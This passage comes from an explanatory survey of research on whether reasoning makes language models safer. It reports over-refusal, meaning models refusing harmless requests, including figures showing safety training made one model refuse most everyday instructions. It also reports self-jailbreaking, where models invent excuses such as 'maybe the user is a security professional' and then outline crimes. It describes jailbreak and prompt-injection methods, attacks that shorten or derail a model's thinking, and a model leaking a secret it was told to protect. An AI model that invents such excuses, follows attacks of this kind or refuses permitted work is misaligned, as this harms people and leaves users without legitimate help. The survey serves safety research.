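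The fall from 36% to 19% may also overstate the benefit. Both levels faced the same 60 attacks, but the lowest level also faced 20 that had beaten the highest, and the highest faced 20 that had beaten the lowest. The contest organizers found that attacks that beat robust models tend to work on weaker ones too, so the lowest level probably faced a harder set. More thinking made the model harder to attack, but even at the highest level, a persistent person got a forbidden answer after about 23 attempts on average.

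### A better judge of the same law

Zaremba and colleagues give four conditions for a model to behave safely under attack:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell instructions from data and knows whose instructions take priority.
2. A safety specification exists that sets out what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification.
4. The model can apply the specification to particular cases, including cases unlike those in its training.

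They argue that thinking helps a model apply known rules to unfamiliar cases, which matters because attackers look for such cases. They don't claim that it helps with the other conditions or makes a model apply the rules perfectly.

They compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. A judge with more time may notice a misleading argument or find the rule that decides a case, but more time does not fix a badly written law. Most of their experiments use clear rules, so that they can test the model without also testing the specification.

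The arithmetic test also makes it much easier for the model to separate instructions from data, because the prompt marks exactly which text to ignore and the attacker cannot remove the boundary. Ordinary emails and web pages have no such guaranteed boundary. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison called the mixing of instructions and data in one stream of tokens the "original sin" of language models. He welcomed OpenAI's result but pointed out that it left this problem unsolved.

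Training can help models withstand attacks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to put the instructions of the company running it above those of users, and users' instructions above text from tools such as web browsers. After training, the model withstood 88.2% of attempts by human red-teamers who adapted their attacks, up from 63.8%. The training tasks had simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, so that a program could grade every answer. The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training because it is often debatable whether an answer to one breaks the rules.

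A model can also reason correctly about conflicting instructions and then fail to act on its conclusion. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, inspected reasoning traces from cases where three models had obeyed the wrong instruction. Qwen3.6 often misjudged which instruction took priority, but in long conversations it increasingly overlooked the right one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it had usually reached the right decision in its trace. In one example, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode and included the secret code.

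A check after the model drafts its answer can prevent such a slip, while more thinking beforehand might not. Kariyappa and Suh had models review their drafts and rewrite those that broke a higher-priority instruction, and also tested a separate check of the input. The better check reduced GPT-5.3's violations by 86% against fixed attacks and by 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence. Spending some of the extra computation on checking may therefore help more than lengthening the original reasoning trace.

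### When the rule is unclear

Thinking helped far less when attackers could rephrase a forbidden request so that it no longer clearly broke a rule. The researchers gave the attacking language model a harmful topic and let it write any prompt that might draw out information about it. For example, it turned a request for help hiding dangerous plans into a general question comparing privacy tools. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking.

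OpenAI also tested a set of clear rules and let the attacker write anything, as in the misuse test. More thinking reduced the attacker's success rate with these rules, so the freedom to rephrase alone does not explain why thinking failed on the misuse requests. The unclear boundary between acceptable and harmful answers seems to matter more.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the automated grader and the model's policy. The grader compared each answer with the original harmful request, but the model saw only the reworded version. For example, if someone asks how people got away with plagiarism in the past, a general answer about copying and paraphrasing might help a teacher as well as a cheat. The grader marked such an answer as a failure, although OpenAI's researchers saw nothing in it that broke the policy.

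*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides independent evidence that graders can make attacks look too successful. People labeled 6,642 answers that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had marked as harmful. Four other automated graders did little better than chance at telling which answers people considered harmful. The attack that looked best in one comparison became the worst after a correction for false alarms. The attacks targeted open models rather than o1, so the study doesn't show how many of OpenAI's cases were mistakes.

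Repeated attempts make at least one false alarm more likely. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful, and the attacker stops at the first apparent success. Even if the model gives only harmless answers, the chance of a false alarm within 25 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, so the attacker would usually appear to succeed.

But a bad grader is only part of the explanation. OpenAI later found a real weakness of this kind in o3, which it had also trained to reason about its policies. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in which o3 refused a request for dangerous technical details when the wording sounded malicious, but supplied the same details when asked in neutral engineering language. The trace for the malicious version cited the policy on weapons, while the published part of the trace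 for the neutral version treated the request as a calculation to get right.

Yuan and colleagues blamed the way OpenAI had framed the decision. Its old policy on wrongdoing asked whether a user was seeking forbidden advice, so a model could either comply or refuse. They changed the question to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For GPT-5, they also changed the training reward:

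reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while a general answer with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 1 gets 0.6. This scoring favors answers that explain a subject without giving the dangerous details. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. Those models differ in many other ways, but safety on such requests also improved in a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training.

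OpenAI's reply is convincing for the plagiarism answer but not as a general defence. If a model follows its policy and still gives dangerous details, a stricter definition of "attack success" would count the attack as successful, and the remedy would be a better policy.

Research on rules supports the same conclusion. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator and gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. During an epidemic lockdown, GPT-4 trapped a couple in the elevator to protect them, then released them because confinement had become harmful too, and both decisions fit a reading of the same rule.

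He and colleagues then tested two remedies borrowed from legal systems on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. They rewrote ambiguous rules and told the models which method of interpretation to use. Each remedy made a panel of models agree more often on whether an answer complied with the rules. A rule that models interpret more consistently is more definite for a reasoning model to apply, though it may still be a bad one.

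Better policies have not fully solved the problem of rewording, since a model's judgment can be unreliable as well as its policy. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that models still changed their behavior after minor paraphrases of requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Some failed to recognize that a request needed caution, while others recognized it but gave unsafe details anyway.

### Images and attacks that shorten thinking

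Images were another exception. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on pictures whose pixels attackers had altered slightly to make AI systems misidentify the object. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of thinking shown. They attribute the small gain to a lack of training on such images. More thinking also improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, so some of the gain may come from better recognition in general rather than resistance to attack.

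If thinking protects a model, attackers have a reason to make it think less. OpenAI's red-teamers found a prompt that did this, and the researchers combined it with 64 many-shot examples. The combined attack succeeded more often than the ordinary many-shot attack, especially against o1-mini, whose reasoning traces it shortened substantially. It was much less effective against o1-preview, though another prompt might have worked better. Other researchers have since made open models skip thinking altogether (*To Think or Not to Think*, 2025).

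So setting a high effort level does not guarantee that the model will think for long when it is attacked. Zaremba and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusually short reasoning, which is easy to detect even when the content of an attack is not. They also checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the model's thinking. In most cases the amount of thinking hardly changed, and in some it increased.

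Long traces can also be a warning sign. At every requested level of reasoning effort except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of traces than in those of median length. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping", a term from an old joke about distracting clever people with an irresistible puzzle. The target model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and the attacking language model sometimes found a way to cause this by giving the target something else to think about.

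This is consistent with higher effort helping on average. As with the logic puzzles, a trace may be unusually long because the model is already confused. Developers can use the effort setting to control how much a model thinks, but not whether it thinks about the rule.

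## How a model can reason its way into harmful help

A model can consider a safety rule and still reason its way to breaking it. In one reasoning trace, a model is asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a store's customers. It writes that this is a serious crime, then adds, "Maybe the user is a security professional trying to test defenses?" Nothing in the request suggests that, but the model goes on to outline the theft.

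Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, computer scientists at Brown University, call this self-jailbreaking, since no user has tried to trick the model. Their paper, *Self-Jailbreaking*, makes the strongest case that learning to reason can make a model less safe, because the problem appeared after training on harmless material, mostly mathematics, science and code.

Warning signs had appeared soon after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's output, a process called distillation. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the distilled model gave safe answers to 46.0% of a broad set of harmful requests, compared with 52.9% for the original Llama. On a test of whether models would run malicious code, safe answers fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. The distilled model also refused slightly more harmless requests, so it hadn't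 simply become more willing to help with any request. R1 itself answered safely more often than V3 on the broad set but much less often on the code test. When both models in a pair gave unsafe answers, the reasoning model's answers tended to be more useful to a wrongdoer.

### Harmless training, harmful answers

Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them with the models they were built from. They gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, and fixed its thinking at 500 tokens. GPT-5 then scored the final answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help), and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack.

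Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against the original models and between 60% and 95% of the time against the reasoning models. Self-jailbreaking appeared in the traces of 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. GPT-5 also detected the self-jailbreaking, and it was fairly reliable when checked against 250 hand-labeled traces. About 94% of the traces it flagged contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93% of all the traces that contained it.

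A mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail scored 2, which was enough to count as harmful, so some of the successes may have been minor. But in the self-jailbreaking cases the researchers studied most closely, about 90% of answers scored 3, meaning they gave an accurate outline with some specific details.

The models' excuses resembled the stories that human attackers tell. A model might assume that the user was a researcher, that the question was hypothetical or that the answer was for a novel. When asked for help with fake calls from the American tax authority, one model speculated that the user might live in a country with different laws. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 training examples behind one of their models, s1.1, for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and found none, so the model had not copied its excuses from those examples. Adding these excuses to harmful requests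 also got past the refusals of the original model and of models from other families.

The models usually identified the requests as harmful. They did so in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces, and when researchers asked three of the reasoning models directly, the models labeled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. The labels are weaker evidence than the traces, because every request in the test was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Still, it seems unlikely that the training had erased the models' knowledge of what is harmful.

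Self-jailbreaking explains only part of the harmful compliance, though. In 40% to 80% of the cases where the model complied, the judge found no excuse in the trace.

### Watching an excuse take effect

To see what an excuse does inside a model, Yong and Bach examined the lists of numbers that its layers compute. A trait such as willingness to comply can correspond to a direction in these lists. The researchers found this direction by giving a model opposite instructions, always to help or always to decline, and subtracting the average internal state in one case from the average in the other. They found a direction for perceived harm in the same way, by telling the model to label every request harmful or every request harmless. They could then score any later state by how far it pointed in each direction:

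score = (h · v) / ‖V‖

Here h is the model's internal state at the end of a sentence, v is the direction for that layer, and ‖V‖ is the combined size of the directions across all layers, which makes scores from different layers comparable.

They applied this mainly to s1.1-7B, a Qwen chatbot fine-tuned on worked science and mathematics problems. At the end of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already scored strongly positive on compliance, while the original Qwen scored strongly negative. So part of the shift toward compliance was present before the model wrote any justification for complying, which fits the view that whether a model will comply is often nearly settled before its reasoning begins.

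The model then moved further toward complying as it reasoned. In one example, a user asked how to create a website promoting white supremacy. The model first noted that promoting hate is illegal in many places. When it suggested that the user might be curious or writing a story, its perceived-harm score fell and its compliance score rose. After several more excuses, it wrote a step-by-step guide, supposedly for education or satire.

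To check whether the excuses caused these shifts, the researchers regenerated each self-jailbreaking sentence in 102 traces until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. This is good evidence that an excuse changes the model's internal state. But the comparison covered only the internal scores, so it doesn't show how often removing an excuse would have prevented a harmful answer.

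A steering experiment came closer to testing the answers. After an excuse, the researchers added the perceived-harm direction to the model's internal state at every token:

new state = old state + α × v

As Yong and Bach increased α, the model refused more often. In the white supremacy example, it began to write that the user might be planning something illegal, and then refused. So perceived harm does influence the decision. But the direction came from prompts that told a model to treat everything as harmful, so steering might also make it refuse harmless requests. Yong and Bach did not measure whether it did.

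### Fifty safety examples

The remedy required surprisingly little extra data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen chatbot, using the same 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of safety reasoning. The safety examples came from STAR-1, a collection of 1,000 traces in the style of deliberative alignment. The table shows attack success rates.

| Test | Without safety examples | With 50 safety examples |
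|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| StrongREJECT, adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| StrongREJECT, requests reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| StrongREJECT, attacker writes the start of the answer | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The model kept its scores in mathematics and science, and the same recipe cut a Llama model's rate on StrongREJECT from 81.7% to 8.1%. Using all 1,000 safety examples was hardly better than using 50. If 50 examples can undo most of the loss in safety, learning to reason does not inevitably make a model unsafe.

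About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking. The model's internal compliance score had fallen, which probably explains why it refused despite that reasoning.

Yong and Bach didn't measure over-refusal. They used questions from XSTest, the usual test for it, but only for identifying the model's internal directions. The retrained model may therefore just be more cautious. This is a reasonable concern because *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that a distilled R1 model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 1.6% to 36.4% after training on STAR-1. Fifty examples mixed into other training may cause less over-refusal, since *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) links it to adding too many safety examples.

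### Taking the thinking away

Because every model in the main experiment thought for 500 tokens, the jump in attack success concerns reasoning training, not longer reasoning.

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of thinking by making models skip the reasoning trace. They also tested the original chatbots, which helps separate the loss of safety due to training from the loss due to thinking. The table shows how often each model refused StrongREJECT requests.

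| Reasoning model | Original chatbot | Reasoning model, thinking | Reasoning model, not thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 79.8% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 88.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 99.2% |

Skipping the reasoning trace recovered about three-quarters of the lost refusals in the smaller OpenThinker model and seven-eighths in the larger one. It recovered only a third in s1.1-32B, a larger version of the model Yong and Bach studied most closely, so most of that model's loss persisted even without a trace in which to justify complying. With the trace skipped, the distilled Llama refused more often than the original chatbot.

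These shares are rough because a model trained to always think first may behave strangely when it can't. OpenThinker-7B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 39% to 16% when it answered without thinking. Zhao and colleagues also did not test over-refusal, so some of the recovered safety may have come from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

Qwen3 models allow a fairer test because their developer built in a switch that turns thinking on or off. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) sent four of these models 300 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if it scored at least 3 out of 5. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model and by 6 to 8 percentage points in the other three. Harmful answers also increased on two other sets of requests.

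Some of these failures were mild. In one example, the user asked for a risky way to bet on GameStop shares and multiply the profits tenfold. The model refused with thinking off, but with thinking on it began working out how to help. Bad financial advice is far less harmful than help with building a weapon.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found smaller increases of 1.7 to 9.1 points in four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The difference was statistically significant in the three smaller models. They also found that a version of OLMo 3 trained to think gave more unsafe answers than another version, but they warn against blaming reasoning for that gap because the two versions had different training data and goals.

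Thinking can therefore make a model less safe even when its parameters stay the same. But the increases in Qwen3 are much smaller than the rise of at least 55 points that followed reasoning training in Yong and Bach's experiment.

Turning thinking off may also give the model a cue to refuse. Yan and colleagues studied a Qwen3 model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. With thinking off, some heads focused on the empty space where the reasoning trace would have been. Disabling those heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than disabling randomly chosen ones. If the empty space does act as a cue to refuse, comparing the model with thinking on and off overstates the harm done by the reasoning itself.

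### Bad habits or long traces

Yan and colleagues think the harm comes from particular habits, which they call effort-minimizing reasoning patterns. They had GPT-4o-mini look for problems in a Qwen3 model's traces on both mathematics and harmful requests, and grouped what it found into three habits:

- **Confirmatory reasoning** justifies the model's first idea without properly checking it.
- **Heuristic reliance** falls back on a familiar pattern or a shortcut.
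- **Instruction deviation** follows only part of the instructions, which can include inventing a missing fact.

Assuming that a thief is a security tester would fit the first habit, in which the model is inclined to finish the task and accepts a convenient reason to do so.

The researchers first encouraged these habits by inserting a sentence at the start of the response. Harmful answers were about 10 points more common, on average, than when the inserted sentence discouraged the habits. But some of the inserted sentences were explicit instructions to make things up or rely on biases, so the model may just have been obeying them.

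Their training experiment is more convincing. They had GPT-4o-mini edit long worked solutions to school mathematics problems into two versions, one with the habits and one without, while keeping the answers correct. They then fine-tuned eight models on each version. Training on the solutions with the bad habits made all eight models more harmful, while training on the solutions without them made five safer. In the smallest Qwen3 model, harmful answers rose by 22.2 points with the habits and fell by 5.7 points without them.

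The two sets of solutions were similar in length, so length alone cannot explain the difference. But these solutions were training examples, and a model might still behave differently when it thinks for longer before answering a user.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize each model's trace and let the model answer from the shorter version. On StrongREJECT, this raised OpenThinker-32B's refusal rate from 46.0% to 65.0%, compared with 88.5% when it had no trace. The rate for s1.1-32B rose by less than 5 points, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, refused slightly less often. Shortening the trace helped less than removing it, although GPT-4o may have changed the trace's tone as well as its length.

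The experiment that capped thinking in DeepSeek-R1 models tested length more directly, but its results differed between two sets of prompts. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a later study of Qwen2.5, doesn't settle the question. It notes that its control experiment changed the training material and format and could not isolate response length.

### Ordinary damage from fine-tuning

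Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety even when the data contains no reasoning, so the loss of safety might have little to do with learning to reason. Yan and colleagues tested this by rewriting school mathematics problems so that the model only had to copy the answer from the text. For example, they changed a question about how many clips Natalia had sold in two months to ask what she had sold, making the answer "clips".

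Across eight models, training on the original problems raised the share of harmful answers by 5.3 points on average, while training on the copying version left it almost unchanged. But in Mistral-7B, copying raised the share by 7.2 points, compared with 11.3 for mathematics. In Mixtral, a larger model from the same developer, copying raised it by 13.3 points and mathematics by 16.6. Ordinary fine-tuning damage could therefore explain most of the increase in those two models.

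In the other six models, copying reduced harmful answers by an average of 3.5 points and mathematics increased them by 2.4. The reasoning may have caused the increase, but the worked solutions were also much longer than the copied answers and gave the models more text to learn from.

One possible cause is that safety and mathematics depend on some of the same parts of a model. To find the parts involved in refusal, the researchers added an openly criminal purpose, such as laundering money, to each harmful request. This made a Qwen3 model refuse far more often. They then identified the neurons (individual units within the model) whose activity increased most.

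Switching those neurons off raised harmful answers by 13.3 points and cut mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered harmful answers by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3. The researchers then measured how far training had weakened the neurons' response to safety requests (S) while strengthening their response to mathematics (M):

reciprocal activation shift = 2SM / (S + M)

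The result is large only if both changes are large. If S and M are both 0.4, the result is 0.4, but if S stays at 0.4 and M is only 0.1, it falls to 0.16. Across four models, this measure's correlation with the rise in harmful answers during training averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.30 to 0.89. The average for random neurons was 0.06.

Yan and colleagues consider this a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new skill damages an old one. Yong and Bach distinguish self-jailbreaking from forgetting because their models still recognized harmful requests. The two explanations are compatible if training weakens a model's tendency to refuse but leaves its ability to recognize harm intact. The model would then recognize that a request is harmful but generate a justification for complying.

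The training method may matter more than the subject. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models fine-tuned on written traces with models that had learned mathematics or code through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3.

They explain this with a proof about reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point. Under certain assumptions, training changes the probability of each line of reasoning as follows:

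new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A larger β penalizes drifting more. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time before training. If refusing and complying earn the same reward, training leaves that rate unchanged. If complying earns 1, refusing earns 0 and β is 0.5, the rate falls to about 55%. A reward for correct mathematics should therefore not affect safety as long as the reward is unrelated to whether the model refuses.

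The proof treats each prompt separately, but training a real model on mathematics changes parameters that also affect how it responds to harmful requests. The shared neurons suggest that this overlap matters. Cho and colleagues' average also includes models with little safety training to lose. When they trained the safer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, harmful answers on their largest test rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That was far below the 50.3% for s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning the same chatbot on traces.

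Yong and Bach list two of their self-jailbreaking models as products of reinforcement learning alone, which seems to contradict Cho and colleagues. But one of the two models, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a distilled R1 model that had already learned from written traces. So UniReason-Qwen3-14B is their only clear example of reinforcement learning alone causing the problem.

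## The view that thinking rarely changes the decision

Ri and colleagues at Princeton University argue that whether a model refuses is usually determined as it finishes reading the prompt, and that the later reasoning includes no serious examination of that choice. This leaves little room for a model to reason its way out of a refusal, which would require the decision to still be open during reasoning.

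The experiments used four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The harmful prompts were 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 requests about subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. The main set of harmless prompts contained 2,885 requests, most of them worded in ways that tend to trigger mistaken refusals.

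### Reading the decision at the first token

Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal state of the model's last layer at the first token of the trace. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that state and uses it to estimate how likely the final answer is to be a refusal. The researchers tested it only on prompts left out of its training.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher chance of refusal to a random prompt the model eventually refused than to a random prompt it eventually answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe's yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally.

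The AUROC was even higher, between 0.90 and 0.97, when harmful and harmless prompts were pooled. But the pooled score is weaker evidence, because a probe could score well just by distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, which wouldn't help it on the harmful set alone.

A probe given only the first word of the trace did little better than chance. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason in two distilled R1 models, which begin most traces with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they go on to refuse.

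Yet changing the first word of the reasoning trace can change the outcome. When Yang and colleagues forced the 8-billion-parameter model to begin its trace with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. In the 7-billion-parameter model it fell from 49.2% to 20.1%. The decision therefore depended heavily on how the trace began, not on the prompt alone.

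### Answering from partial traces

To find out when the decision stops moving, Ri and colleagues cut traces short. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each, and had the model give eight final answers from every partial trace. They then calculated how much those answers disagreed:

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the eight answers that are refusals. If all eight are refusals, q is 1 and the result is 4 × 1 × 0 = 0. If seven are refusals, q is 0.875 and the result is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. An even split between refusals and other answers gives 1. If each answer independently had a 50% chance of being a refusal, the average result would be 0.875.

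In all four models, the average was below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace, and it fell further as the model kept more of the trace. An average of 0.2 would result if slightly more than half the partial traces each gave identical answers and the rest each gave one answer that differed from the others.

However, this measure shows only whether answers from the same partial trace agree with each other, not whether they match the answer the full trace would produce. A model that refused all eight times after 20% of its trace and complied all eight times at the end would score zero at both points.

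The sentence-level test does compare different points in a trace. Ri and colleagues had three commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Whenever a trace switched sides, the researchers cut it just before and just after the switch and sampled 100 answers from each cut. Suppose a model writes that a question about locks might come from a burglar, then decides that the user is probably a hobbyist. If 97 of 100 answers are refusals before the switch and 96 are refusals after it, the switch had almost no effect on the model's decision.

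Only 15% to 34% of traces contained any change of stance, and 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three-quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 changes per trace, but only about one in ten traces contained a change that affected the answer.

The labels are somewhat noisy, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of the passages. With 100 answers on each side, the test can also miss modest effects. If the answers start evenly split, a shift of less than about 14 percentage points would usually not count as significant. Still, when a change did have a significant effect, it moved the answer in the direction the text implied 87% to 98% of the time. Real deliberation about safety seems to occur in these models, but rarely.

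Kim and Kumar reached a similar view in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). They gave 1,000 jailbreaks to four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and scored how harmful the traces and answers were. Most traces never explored anything harmful. When one did, the answer tended to be harmful too. Models often try a wrong approach to a mathematics problem and then correct it, but these models seldom began to explore a harmful response and then turned back, and Kim and Kumar call such reasoning a "rubber stamp".

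### Thinking on and off

For each prompt, Ri and colleagues also compared the majority decision across 32 answers without thinking to the majority decision across 32 answers with thinking. The two matched for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

When decisions changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly became more compliant, giving more harmful answers but refusing fewer harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. When the researchers let models use different fractions of their natural reasoning trace, most again complied more as they thought for longer. Forcing models to think past their natural stopping point, by blocking the end of the trace, made little further difference.

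In these results, thinking changed the decision more often than "rarely" suggests. A model that changes its decision on 30% of prompts could become much more or much less safe. Yan and colleagues' finding that thinking made Qwen3 models more harmful could hold even if most prompts kept their label. The stronger evidence against the idea that models deliberate is that none of the four models improved on both kinds of prompt.

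GPT-OSS may differ from the others because of its training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that the company used deliberative alignment to teach the model to refuse illicit requests, resist jailbreaks and prioritize some instructions over others. This suggests that models use extra thinking to find reasons to refuse if they were trained to consult safety rules in their traces, and to find ways to help if they were trained mainly to solve problems.

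Comparing four models from four developers cannot prove that, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-OSS also has no official setting for turning thinking off, only low, medium and high effort, so answering without a reasoning trace may have been unusual for it.

Even if deliberative alignment explains the difference, it didn't make GPT-OSS better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones on this test. OpenAI had found that o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o without refusing more of the harmless requests in XSTest. GPT-OSS-20B also does well on XSTest, refusing only 7.9% of the harmless requests, but XSTest is an easy test and can miss most over-refusal. The same model refused 58.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, one of the harder collections that Ri and colleagues used.

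### Defences that trade one error for another

Many researchers have tried to make models think more about safety. Ri and colleagues tested nine of these defences on all four models. Three insert text into the model's thinking. SafePath, for example, starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first." The other six retrain the model. Of these, STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, ThinkSafe trains on safe traces the model produced itself, and RAPO uses reinforcement learning to reward an amount of safety analysis that suits the risk.

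The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of right decisions if half the requests were harmful and half harmless.

| Model and defence | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no defence | 86.9% | 6.0% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 62% |
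| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no defence | 26.5% | 44.9% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SafePath | 22.5% | 48.8% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, RAPO | 44.0% | 67.5% | 44% |

No defence lowered both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate in any model. Most lowered the first but raised the second. STAR-1 raised GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate and lowered its over-refusal rate, perhaps because training on another model's traces overwrote some of OpenAI's training.

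The share of right decisions on Qwen3-8B did rise, from 54% to as much as 65%. Training may have made the model slightly more discerning, but greater caution alone could also explain the rise. The undefended model answered almost everything, and the first requests such a model starts to refuse are likely to be the most blatant ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was already cautious, none of the defences in the table made a noticeable improvement.

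Other studies also found that safety training causes over-refusal, though the amount varies widely. Yang and colleagues report that STAR-1 raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 1.6% to 44.8%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* that the rate rose only from 4.4% to 6.0% in a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters.

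Some training makes a model refuse ordinary requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* tested R2D, a method that teaches models to reason about safety as they answer. With R2D, Qwen3-8B refused 98.5% of harmful requests, up from 73.6%. It also refused 71.8% of a sample of 500 everyday instructions, up from 11.8%.

One plausible explanation, from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), is that models trained on examples of refusals learn to react to harmless cues as well as harmful ones, as with the nursing student who asks about poison. A longer trace doesn't help if the model has already reacted to the cue and uses the trace to justify refusing.

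Inserted reminders didn't make models deliberate more, either. They usually reduced how often the reasoning in a trace switched sides, including the switches that affected the answer. But inserted text may be a poor test of a model's own thinking. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with sampling many continuations from the model and picking one with the desired content. The failure of reminders is therefore weaker evidence against deliberation than Ri and colleagues' tests, which sampled answers from the models' own partial traces.

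### Predictable decisions and useful thinking

A probe might predict the outcome because it detects features of the prompt that will shape the model's reasoning, even if the model has not yet reached a decision. Similarly, a teacher who knows a pupil well can often predict whether the pupil will solve an equation, but the pupil still has to do the working.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and probed the model just before it first mentioned a wrong one. The probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but identified the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. A researcher who probed only for the final answer, just before the model wrote it, could therefore mistake a signal about the next word for evidence of a decision.

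That mistake is unlikely at the first token of a safety trace, because the next word is usually some version of "Okay". Han and colleagues also found the reverse pattern when they tested Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions, where the eventual answer was much easier to read than the next one mentioned. Still, as they warn, being able to read an answer in a model's internal state doesn't show that the model has committed to it.

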